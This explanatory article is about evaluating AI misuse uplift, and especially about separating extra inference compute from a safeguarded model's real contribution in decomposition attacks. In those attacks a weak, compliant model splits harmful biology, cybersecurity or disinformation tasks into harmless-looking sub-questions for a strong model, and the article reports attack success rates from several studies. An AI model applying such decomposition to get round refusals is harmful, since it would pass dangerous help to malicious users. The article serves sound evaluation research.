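# Separating uplift from extra inference compute in evaluations of AI misuse

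## What misuse uplift is, and why extra computation confuses its measurement

Companies that sell access to the most capable language models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. Before releasing a model, they also try to estimate how much help a malicious user could still get from it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts these misuse evaluations into automated tests, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw harmful output from the model) and human uplift trials, which compare people who can use the model with similar people who cannot.

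*Uplift* is the gain over what the user could have done without the model. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook, even if its output looks alarming. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift should become a core measure of AI safety, but they concede that a large human trial can take months, while new models arrive far faster. A faster test uses a second language model as the attacker. Evaluators take a less capable model that complies with harmful requests, let it ask the safeguarded model harmless-looking questions, and count how many more harmful tasks it completes than it does alone. But this procedure also uses far more computation on each task, which can raise a model's score by itself.

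### Two models and a three-step attack

The *strong model* in such a test is a capable model with safeguards that refuses direct harmful requests. The *weak model* is less capable but complies, and it represents what an attacker already has. Attackers can plausibly get such a model because many developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from these open-weight models than from closed ones, for example by further training. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) adds that open-weight models have historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months, though the gap is closing. It also treats the weak model as a cheap, imperfect proxy for a person without expertise.

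*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that two models can together complete harmful tasks that each usually fails alone. The tasks were to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. In a single attempt, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, succeeded on 2% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus on none. Together they succeeded on about 43%, with Claude doing the difficult, innocent part of the work and Llama the easy, malicious part. The researchers found that the Claude models failed alone because they nearly always refused, while most of the open-weight models nearly always responded but often lacked the skill. Another language model graded the results, and all of these systems are now old, but this division of labour does not depend on their age.

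In that experiment a human decided in advance who would do what. A *decomposition attack* in the form that matters here automates the decision, and it has three steps:

1. **Split.** The weak model receives the harmful task $X$ and writes $n$ sub-questions $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that look harmless on their own.
2. **Answer.** The strong model answers each sub-question in a separate request, which yields $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. It never sees $X$.
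3. **Combine.** The weak model reads the answers next to the original task and produces a final answer $Y$.

Brown and colleagues write the whole chain as

$$X \xrightarrow{W} \{X_i\} \xrightarrow{S} \{Y_i\} \xrightarrow{W} Y,$$

with $W$ for the weak model and $S$ for the strong one. They give both ends of the chain to the weak model on purpose. The attacker is supposed not to know the answer, and a more knowledgeable splitter could slip it into the sub-questions, in which case the test would partly measure the splitter.

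### The uplift formula

The *misuse rate* is the proportion of malicious tasks in a dataset that a model completes accurately under a given method of attack. Accuracy is part of the definition, so a model that complies and gets the answer wrong scores nothing. From two such rates Brown and colleagues define *misuse uplift*:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T).$$

$T$ is the set of tasks, which must be the same in both terms. $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the misuse rate when the attacker uses the strong model, here through a decomposition attack. $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the misuse rate of the weak model under *direct querying*, where one model gets the whole question in one request. $\Delta(T)$ is a difference in percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, answered 68% of one set of biology questions alone, 78% with help from GPT-5 and 88% with help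 from Gemini 2.5. The uplift was therefore 10 points from GPT-5 and 20 from Gemini, with reported uncertainties of 5 and 4 points.

Uplift can also be measured as a ratio instead of a difference. For human trials, Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it, so that a value of 1 means no uplift. They like that a ratio has no unit and can be compared across tasks with different scales. If people score zero without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. The difference is easier to interpret on multiple-choice tests, because a model with no relevant knowledge still scores about 25% by guessing among four options. The denominator therefore doesn't fall to zero, and the ratio cannot rise much above 4.

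Either measure needs difficult tasks. If the weak model already completes 90% of them, the strong model cannot add more than 10 points, whatever it knows. Brown and colleagues found that existing safety benchmarks were either easy for weak models or, where they were difficult, drew hardly any refusals from strong ones. So they built their own, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD), named after defences that follow a user's queries over time. It has 50 biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions, all multiple-choice, which a series of automatic filters left over from thousands of machine-written candidates. The questions are meant to satisfy three criteria:

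| Criterion | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Weak models do no better than random guessing | Leaves room for uplift |
| C2 | Strong, safeguarded models refuse the question | Makes the question a real test of safeguards |
| C3 | Helpful-only models can answer it | Shows that the task is feasible |

A *helpful-only model* is a strong model without refusal training. Evaluators often have access to one, but attackers usually do not. Without C3, a low score could mean that a question has no good answer.

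GPT-5 scored 1.3% on the biology questions when the evaluators asked it directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The score was 45.3% when Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose own score was close to guessing, split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers. Gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller. Both sets are small, so a single biology question changes the score by 2 percentage points and a single cybersecurity question by almost 7.

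### Two ways to spend computation on an answer

*Test-time compute*, also called inference compute, is computation spent while a model answers rather than during training. It comes in two basic forms, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) separates by whether later computations depend on earlier ones. In the *sequential* form, they do, as when the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or criticises its first answer and then revises it. In the *parallel* form, the model attempts the same question several times independently, and a rule picks one of the attempts, such as a majority vote or a judgement by the model itself.

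The picking is harder than it sounds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the success of a parallel method into two factors,

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = P(O)\,P(S \mid O),$$

where $O$ is the event that at least one attempt is correct and $S$ the event that the submitted answer is correct. In their mathematics test the model Qwen3-Next produced a correct attempt on 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct answer on only 30 of them. For the other eight, the computation had already found the solution and the selection step threw it away.

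Researchers disagree about whether sequential or parallel methods make better use of a fixed compute budget. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found that sequential refinement beat parallel voting in 95.6% of the configurations they tried at equal compute. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds no demonstrated advantage for off-the-shelf models in the sequential methods it reviews, and cites studies in which these methods often brought no benefit. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish another form, search over partial answers, and object to treating all these forms as interchangeable amounts of one "budget". They want evaluators to treat the model, instructions, selection rule and budget together as the system being tested.

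Extra inference compute can raise scores enough to matter for safety evaluations. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave up to twelve models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budget (a token is a word or part of one) on benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity tasks, and much less on others. They recommend reporting a model's capability as a curve over compute and comparing models at matched budgets.

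A decomposition attack combines parallel and sequential computation. The strong model answers the sub-questions independently, which is parallel, although each call handles only a piece of the task. The weak model then conditions its final answer on all the replies, which is sequential. If both models were the same, the attack would be an ordinary way to spend more test-time compute.

### The confound

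In Brown and colleagues' main comparison, each attack could make up to twelve calls to the strong model per task. One call to split the question and another to combine the answers bring the maximum to fourteen, whereas the weak baseline in the uplift formula comes from direct querying. Both the model that answers the sub-questions and the number of calls and tokens used per task therefore change between $r_{\text{weak}}$ and $r_{\text{attack}}$.

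Suppose a weak model answers 25% of a set of questions in a single attempt and 50% after twelve assisted calls. The uplift is 25 percentage points, and at least three explanations could account for it.

One possible explanation is that the strong model's answers contained facts the weak model needed to answer the questions but lacked. Most people would first interpret the number this way, and it would mean that the safeguarded model is a source of danger.

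*The extra computation.* The weak model would have gained from twelve more calls to any model, including itself. A gain of that size is plausible. If the weak model had an independent 25% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, three attempts would contain at least one correct answer about 58% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$, though the model would still need some way to recognise that answer. The assumption of equal chances could also be badly wrong. A model that always gets the same quarter of the questions right gains nothing from repetition, and neither does a model that guesses blindly among four options and takes a majority vote.

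A weak model is supposed to be willing to help, but some open-weight models refuse part of the time. If the model in the example refused some questions when it was given them whole, but answered them when they were split into pieces, then its 25% baseline was too low, and some of the measured uplift only corrects that error.

These explanations can all be true together, in any proportion. Brown and colleagues report that the attack's success correlates strongly with the share of sub-questions the strong model was willing to answer, which was 48.3% for GPT-5 and 42.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This correlation doesn't separate the effect of the strong model's knowledge from that of extra computation, because a refused sub-question adds neither knowledge nor useful computation.

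A little algebra makes the gap in the data visible. Let $r_{\text{weak}}^{B}$ be the success rate of the weak model when it works alone but may spend the attack's entire budget $B$. Leaving out $T$ for brevity,

$$\Delta = \left(r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}^{B}\right) + \left(r_{\text{weak}}^{B} - r_{\text{weak}}\right).$$

The left bracket is what the strong model contributes at equal computation, and the right bracket is what the extra computation contributes without the strong model. If the weak model in the example would reach 30% alone on the larger budget, the strong model accounts for 20 of the 25 points and computation for 5, whereas at 45% the split is reversed. An evaluation that reports only $r_{\text{attack}}$ and $r_{\text{weak}}$ gives the sum, and measuring those two rates more precisely would not separate the parts. The missing rate, the weak model's success alone on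 the larger budget, varies with how the model spends that budget. To investigate it, evaluators can rerun the procedure with one model in every role, and they can run it on questions that the strong model answers readily.

### What depends on the answer

Developers' own commitments depend on this kind of comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, meaning help the novices could not have had otherwise. If a freely available model could gain the same 25 points by computing longer on its own, restricting the strong model would prevent little and would burden its legitimate users. A regulator who wrongly attributed the gain to extra computation, however, would leave a real source of dangerous help unrestricted.

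Extra computation can itself count as uplift, however. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has an exact copy of the developer's model but can run it at only about one token per second, while the developer's hardware runs it at a hundred. Access to the developer's service would help this attacker a great deal without adding any knowledge, and the researchers count that speed as legitimate uplift. So it matters whether the attacker could have obtained the computation elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues make the related point that performance at high compute is informative about well-resourced actors, and performance at low compute about misuse by people with few resources.

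Whether a cheaper model can match a stronger one by using more computation seems to vary by task. Yang and colleagues gave five low-cost models up to four times the budget of one answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. In programming, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 91 to 97 correct out of 100 with two attempts per problem. Opus scored 93, or 99 after the researchers supplied a software library that its programs had needed. In multi-step work with everyday apps, the best of the cheaper models completed 82 of 160 tasks, compared with 148 for Opus, and extra computation had barely improved its score. All of these tasks were harmless and mostly required reasoning and careful execution. Extra computation may have quite a different effect on a biology question that depends on an obscure fact.

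## What more computation can and cannot add to a model's knowledge

Some questions depend on a single obscure fact, such as the year in which a little-known researcher won a prize. A model may need some computation to retrieve the year if it was in the training data, but if it wasn't, the model can only guess, even after an hour of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) formalizes this intuition as a theorem and reports experiments on 14 models. The theorem matters for misuse uplift because it identifies a kind of gain that a weak model's extra computation cannot explain. However, it applies less widely than it first appears to, because three studies from 2026 found that language models often fail to produce facts they have stored when they answer immediately, and that reasoning helps them recall some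 of these facts.

### Why computation cannot create information

The argument starts from an idealised kind of question. A question $c$ has a finite set $R_c$ of candidate answers, and the correct answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of them:

$$\Pr[A = r \mid c] = \frac{1}{|R_c|} \quad \text{for every } r \in R_c.$$

The correct answers to different questions are also independent of one another. Zhao and colleagues call such answers *arbitrary facts*, an idea they take from earlier work on why language models make things up. Birthdays are a near example, since learning a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next one. Under this assumption, an answer can be part of a model's knowledge only if it appeared in training.

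They then define a *compute-only* method as one that sends $k$ queries to a trained model $\hat p$, chooses each query based on the question and the replies so far, and turns the complete transcript $T_k$ into a final answer $\hat R$. It may also use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. The definition includes a long chain of reasoning and a majority vote over many attempts. It also includes a decomposition attack in which the same model does the splitting, answering and combining, since each step then consists of queries to that model. It excludes search engines, second models, programs that check an answer, and any further training.

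With a compute-only method, the truth can reach the output by one route only:

$$A \longrightarrow \hat p \longrightarrow T_k \longrightarrow \hat R.$$

The correct answer $A$ influences the training data, which shape the model. The model produces the replies in the transcript $T_k$, and the method computes its output from the transcript. To prove that $A$ affects $T_k$ only through the model, Zhao and colleagues examine the transcript one exchange at a time. Each query depends on the question, the earlier exchanges and perhaps chance, and each reply depends on the query and the model. Neither depends directly on $A$, so for a given model each possible transcript has the same probability whichever answer is correct.

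*Mutual information*, written $I(A;B \mid c)$, measures how much $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$, on average, for somebody who already has the question. According to a standard result, the data-processing inequality, no step along such a chain can add information about its starting point. Therefore

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T_k \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

The number of queries does not appear on the right-hand side, so making more queries does not raise the ceiling. If the training data contained nothing about an arbitrary fact, the ceiling is zero. But the ceiling applies to what the model stores. A model's first answer may use much less than that, and extra computation can help it use the rest.

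### From the ceiling to an error rate

Fano's inequality, another standard result, converts the ceiling into a minimum error rate. Let $P_{\text{err}}$ be the probability that the final answer is wrong, $I_{\text{stored}}$ the ceiling from the previous formula, and $m$ the number of equally likely candidate answers. Then

$$P_{\text{err}} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I_{\text{stored}} + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

The table shows this calculation for two sizes of answer set. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

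| Candidate answers | Error rate of blind guessing | Minimum error, nothing stored | Minimum error, one bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 90% | about 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

With 1,000 candidates and no stored information, $\log 2 / \log 1000$ is about 0.10, so any compute-only method errs at least about 90% of the time. The bound is weaker with four options, where $\log 2 / \log 4$ is one half. The formula then guarantees a minimum error rate of only 50%, although a model without any information is wrong 75% of the time. One stored bit, enough to rule out two of the four options, lowers the guaranteed minimum to zero.

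Much of this looseness arises because the formula replaces a term that depends on the error rate with its largest possible value, $\log 2$. The full form of Fano's inequality gives an error rate of exactly 75% when there are four options and the model has no information. It also shows that an average of 0.14 bits per question can be enough to score 45%, whereas answering every question correctly takes 2 bits per question. The small model in Brown and colleagues' biology test scored about 45% with GPT-5's help. A weak model might well store 0.14 bits of information about each answer, and the theorem cannot rule this out.

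The possible answers to real questions are also not equally likely. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to uneven probabilities by replacing $\log m$ with the actual uncertainty about the answer. If one candidate is far more plausible than the others, the uncertainty is small, and a model can score well by picking that candidate. The bound meaningfully limits a model's score only when there are many candidates and they are about equally likely, which is true of few multiple-choice tests.

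### What a second model changes

The picture is different if the method can consult an outside source $O$. The transcript then depends on the model and the source together, and the inequality becomes

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;(\hat p, O) \mid c).$$

Adding a source cannot lower the ceiling, and it raises the ceiling if the source holds information about the answer that the model lacks. Zhao and colleagues have search engines and other tools in mind, but a strong model that answers a weak model's sub-questions is also such a source. Information about the correct answer can reach the final answer through the strong model's training as well as the weak model's. Each sub-question the strong model refuses limits how much of its information can get through.

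Suppose a weak model stores nothing about a set of arbitrary facts, and its score rises well above chance when a strong model answers its sub-questions. No amount of computation by the weak model could have produced that rise, so the information must have come from the strong model. But if the weak model did store something relevant, it could have been capable of reaching the same score alone with more computation.

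Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish two situations. A question is *compute-limited* for a model that has the needed information but fails to extract or use it, and extra computation can help. It is *information-limited* for a model whose information about the answer is weak or missing, and computation alone cannot make up for that. The same question can be compute-limited for a strong model and information-limited for a weak one. A question can also have parts of both kinds, and Zhao and colleagues write the answer to such a question as $A = f(c, K)$, where $K$ is background knowledge and $f$ is the reasoning applied to it. For example, a science question may require a principle, which the model has or lacks, and then some steps of reasoning. More computation may help with those steps, even though by the theorem it cannot add new facts.

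### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, which covers short facts on subjects from science to television, 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what many people want to know, and all 824 from FRAMES, which often require a model to combine several facts. Depending on the model, they lengthened the reasoning with an effort setting or a token budget, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers checked 300 of its grades against human judgement and found two disagreements.

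More reasoning hardly changed most models' accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change on any benchmark. The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both gained more than 6 percentage points on SimpleQA as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then levelled off. The smallest budget had often cut off their reasoning before it finished. Parallel computation did little better. A majority vote over 15 attempts left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 4 points on SimpleQA.

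Longer reasoning did change how often models attempted an answer. Most of them had instructions to answer only when they were sure. On SimpleQA, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. One question asked when a Toronto computer scientist became a fellow of an AI society. At low effort, the model considered several years and said it didn't know. At high effort, it supported 2005 with a list of fellows it claimed to remember and gave that year as its answer, but the correct year was 1993.

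On a four-option test, a model that guesses blindly instead of answering "I don't know" gains a quarter of a correct answer per guess on average, which could look like knowledge. On open-ended questions, this change would not show up in the misuse rate, because the rate counts only correct answers and a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". An evaluation that uses multiple-choice tests should therefore report how often the weak model declined to answer, with and without help.

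Zhao and colleagues illustrate the two situations most directly. They gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more computation raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The contrast fits the theorem, but the model with the tool could use its extra computation to fetch more documents, so its information grew as well. Similarly, each additional call to the strong model in a decomposition attack adds computation and may also bring in a new fact.

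### What reasoning can retrieve

These experiments mostly compared some reasoning with more, whereas *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with none. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let a user switch reasoning on or off, so each model had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". For each question, the researchers sampled 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers was correct.

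Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of $k$. Sampling more answers without reasoning did not make up the difference, so Gekhman and colleagues describe the additional answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning. However, an answer that doesn't appear in a hundred attempts might still appear in later ones. Pass@k also counts a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones, although single-attempt accuracy rose too.

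This is surprising because answering the questions takes hardly any logic. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions ask for one fact, and the gains were no larger on questions labelled complex than on the others. Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first is a *computational buffer*. A language model performs a fixed amount of processing for each token, so additional tokens allow more processing, whatever their content. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain depended on length as well as the switch to reasoning mode. Genuine reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly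 smaller versions of the two sets, so the filler seems to have recovered most of the benefit on a single attempt. Over many attempts, it fell short of genuine reasoning, and on SimpleQA it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The other explanation is *factual priming*, in which the right answer may become easier to retrieve when a model writes down facts related to the question. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. The list helped considerably more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it answered at once, but could after reading its own list of the other kings. Because the filter might have let hints through, the researchers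 also tried a stricter one that removed every fact mentioning the answer, and the benefit shrank but remained considerable.

Priming can also mislead a model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Difficult questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates this gap. The gap was smaller but in the same direction when different attempts at the same question were compared.

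*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and could recall them. The researchers cut each fact from its original passage. They counted the fact as *encoded* if a model, without reasoning, could complete the passage or answer a question placed after it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two of these questions ran in the original direction, such as where a band first played, and two ran in reverse, such as which band first played at that place. A model answered each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

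The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, and 10–20% were accessible only through reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those, and reasoning added another 20 percentage points.

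In this study, models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not directly know, and 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Some of the latter may have been encoded in a way that the test missed, and the models may have inferred or guessed others. Reasoning thus helped mainly when the model had already encoded the fact. However, the facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Models may lack specialised technical knowledge far more often.

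### How far the findings conflict

The theorem and the recall studies agree, because a fact that reasoning brings out was already in the model and the ceiling $I(A;\hat p \mid c)$ already allowed for it. The experiments also agree with each other more than their titles suggest. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning with no reasoning and found large gains. GPT-5 rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA with an average of about 480 reasoning tokens. The share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from about 45% to 74%, so the improvement did not come merely from answering more questions. Increasing the reasoning effort further added little.

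The curve therefore most likely rises steeply over the first few hundred tokens and then levels off. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) also found that models do much better with some reasoning than with none. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1% and that of the smaller Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%.

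Researchers still disagree about what the plateau means. Zhao and colleagues explain it by missing or weakly represented information. But Calderon and colleagues found that even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts, nearly all of which they had encoded. A plateau may therefore mean that the model lacks a fact, or that it has stored the fact but this way of using extra computation doesn't retrieve it. Ma and Hewitt's results support the second explanation in some cases. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason better about trivia, and its score on separate test questions from TriviaQA rose by another 10 points. On SimpleQA, which tests more obscure facts, the same training raised its score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

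### What a weak model could gain on its own

In a decomposition attack, the weak model reads several paragraphs of relevant facts before it gives its final answer. Gekhman and colleagues showed that such text can help without adding new information, both by giving the model more tokens to process and by priming it. A weak model that wrote and answered its own sub-questions would produce similar text, so it might gain from decomposition without a strong model. Evaluators can check this by running the whole procedure with the weak model alone.

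How much a model could gain from more computation depends on what it stores, and the evidence is mixed. Gekhman and colleagues found that less capable models benefited more from reasoning, but their least capable model had 32 billion parameters. Very small models seem to have little to retrieve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Ma and Hewitt's study improved only from 11.8% to 12.7% on TriviaQA, and Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B went from 3.8% to 3.3% on SimpleQA. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. A mid-sized weak model may therefore have the most room for unaided gains, because it has stored a good deal but retrieves it poorly.

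The gain from extra computation also depends on the weak model's baseline. If direct querying forces the model to answer at once, the decomposition procedure will add much of the benefit of reasoning. If the baseline already allows a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it includes the easy part of that benefit, and any later gain is harder to attribute to computation. Multiple-choice questions may further reduce the recall problem. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognised an answer among options when they could not produce it unprompted, particularly for questions asked in reverse.

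Priming also makes the strong model's help harder to interpret. Suppose a strong model mentions a fact that helps the weak model recall a second fact it had already stored. The strong model has helped, but without supplying the decisive information. If the weak model could have written the first fact itself, it did not need the strong model. But if its own attempt would have been wrong, the strong model helped by being accurate, and the results on false facts suggest that accuracy could matter a great deal.

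### Measuring what the answers leak

Evaluators cannot observe $I(A;\hat p \mid c)$ directly in a language model, so they need a measurable substitute. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how far the strong model's answers shifted the weak model's belief in the correct option of a multiple-choice question. They defined this belief as the probability that the weak model assigned to the correct option as its next token. They used 744 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that automatic safety filters had flagged. The weak models had roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the strong ones had about 70 billion.

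Let $q$ be the question, $a^*$ the correct option and $h$ the collected sub-questions and answers. *Impermissible information leakage* (IIL) is

$$\mathrm{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

The logarithm compares the belief after reading $h$ with the belief before. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because the logarithm alone gives the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both rises are ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker with a usable answer. With natural logarithms, the weighted measure is 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second. It captures changes in confidence that a count of correct answers misses.

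For theoretical work on defences, they average the leakage over all the replies the strong model might give. This average resembles mutual information but includes only changes in belief about harmful answers. If the replies convince an attacker of a harmless falsehood, the mutual information is large even though the developer has no reason to mind.

IIL subtracts what the weak model believed before the attack, as the uplift formula does, and it has the same flaw. The weak model's earlier belief is measured with only the question in its context, while its later belief is measured with a long text added. If that text helps by giving the weak model room for more computation, or by prompting it to recall a fact it had already stored, IIL counts the effect as leakage from the strong model.

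Random changes in belief can also look like leakage. Suppose a weak model starts with a belief of 0.25 in the correct option on every question. After reading an uninformative text, it moves to 0.5 on half of the questions and to 0 on the other half. Its average belief in the correct option is still 0.25, but the average IIL is about 0.17, because the formula gives 0.35 for each rise and nothing for each fall to zero. Glukhov and colleagues also report how often an initially wrong answer became right, which has a similar weakness. A model that guessed again among four options would correct a quarter of its mistakes, and the figure doesn't count the right answers that would become wrong.

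A third measurement would address both problems. Let $h_W$ be the text that results when the weak model answers its own sub-questions, and $h_S$ the text with the strong model's answers. Then

$$\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h_S, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)} = \log \frac{p(a^* \mid h_S, q)}{p(a^* \mid h_W, q)} + \log \frac{p(a^* \mid h_W, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

The last term contains whatever the weak model gains from reading its own text, including the buffer effect, priming and random shifts in belief. The term before it contains the effect of having the strong model write the answers instead.

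## Running the whole procedure with one model

The text $h_W$, in which the weak model answers its own sub-questions, can also provide a control for success rates. Evaluators run the decomposition attack a second time and send the sub-questions to the weak model instead of the strong one. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, they compare

$$X \xrightarrow{W} \{X_i\} \xrightarrow{S} \{Y_i\} \xrightarrow{W} Y \quad \text{with} \quad X \xrightarrow{W} \{X_i\} \xrightarrow{W} \{Y_i\} \xrightarrow{W} Y.$$

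This second run is the *same-model control*. In both runs, the weak model splits the task and combines the answers, with the same instructions and the same number of calls. Only the model that answers the sub-questions changes. If the gain disappears when the weak model answers them itself, something in the strong model's answers produced it. If the gain remains, the attacker did not need the strong model. Ideally, evaluators use the same sub-questions in both runs, because splitting the task again adds random differences.

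Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the success rate of the one-model run. The uplift then splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}} = \left(r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{same}}\right) + \left(r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{weak}}\right).$$

The left bracket is the effect of having the strong model write the sub-answers. The right bracket is the effect of the procedure itself, which includes the extra calls, the longer text that the weak model reads before it answers, and any change in how often it refuses. The formula resembles the earlier one with $r_{\text{weak}}^{B}$, the weak model's success rate when given the attack's full budget. But $r_{\text{same}}$ measures only one way of using that budget, and other ways may work better for the weak model.

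Jones and colleagues used this control in their study of paired models, released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They wanted to know whether their attacks worked because they combined two models or merely because they decomposed the task. The models they tested, from the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons between the rates are still the most varied published example of how the control behaves.

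### Three tasks with and without a second model

The code experiment had 300 items, made from 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws each. A stronger model wrote an ordinary program, and the weak model then edited it to include the flaw. In the control, the weak model did both steps. GPT-4 judged whether the final program worked and contained the flaw. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded on 24.3% of the items in a single attempt, on 17.0% when it did both steps, and on 49.7% when Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary program.

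Two other experiments used automatic decomposition. The weak model proposed three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, a second model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as references. In one experiment, the goal was to produce 130 hacking scripts. In the other, it was to write tweets that would lower a reader's opinion of a politician, given the reader's past tweets. GPT-4 played the readers, whose past tweets came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. The last two columns of this table apply the formula above to Jones and colleagues' results, in percentage points.

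| Task and weak model | One attempt | Decomposing alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Effect of decomposing | Effect of Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | +1.3 | +39.4 |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | −7.3 | +32.7 |
| Code, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | −9.0 | +15.0 |
| Scripts, Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% | −0.8 | +3.9 |
| Scripts, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% | −2.3 | +13.0 |
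| Tweets for one reader, Mistral 7B | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% | +20.7 | +3.7 |
| Tweets for two readers, Mistral 7B | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% | +7.6 | +8.4 |

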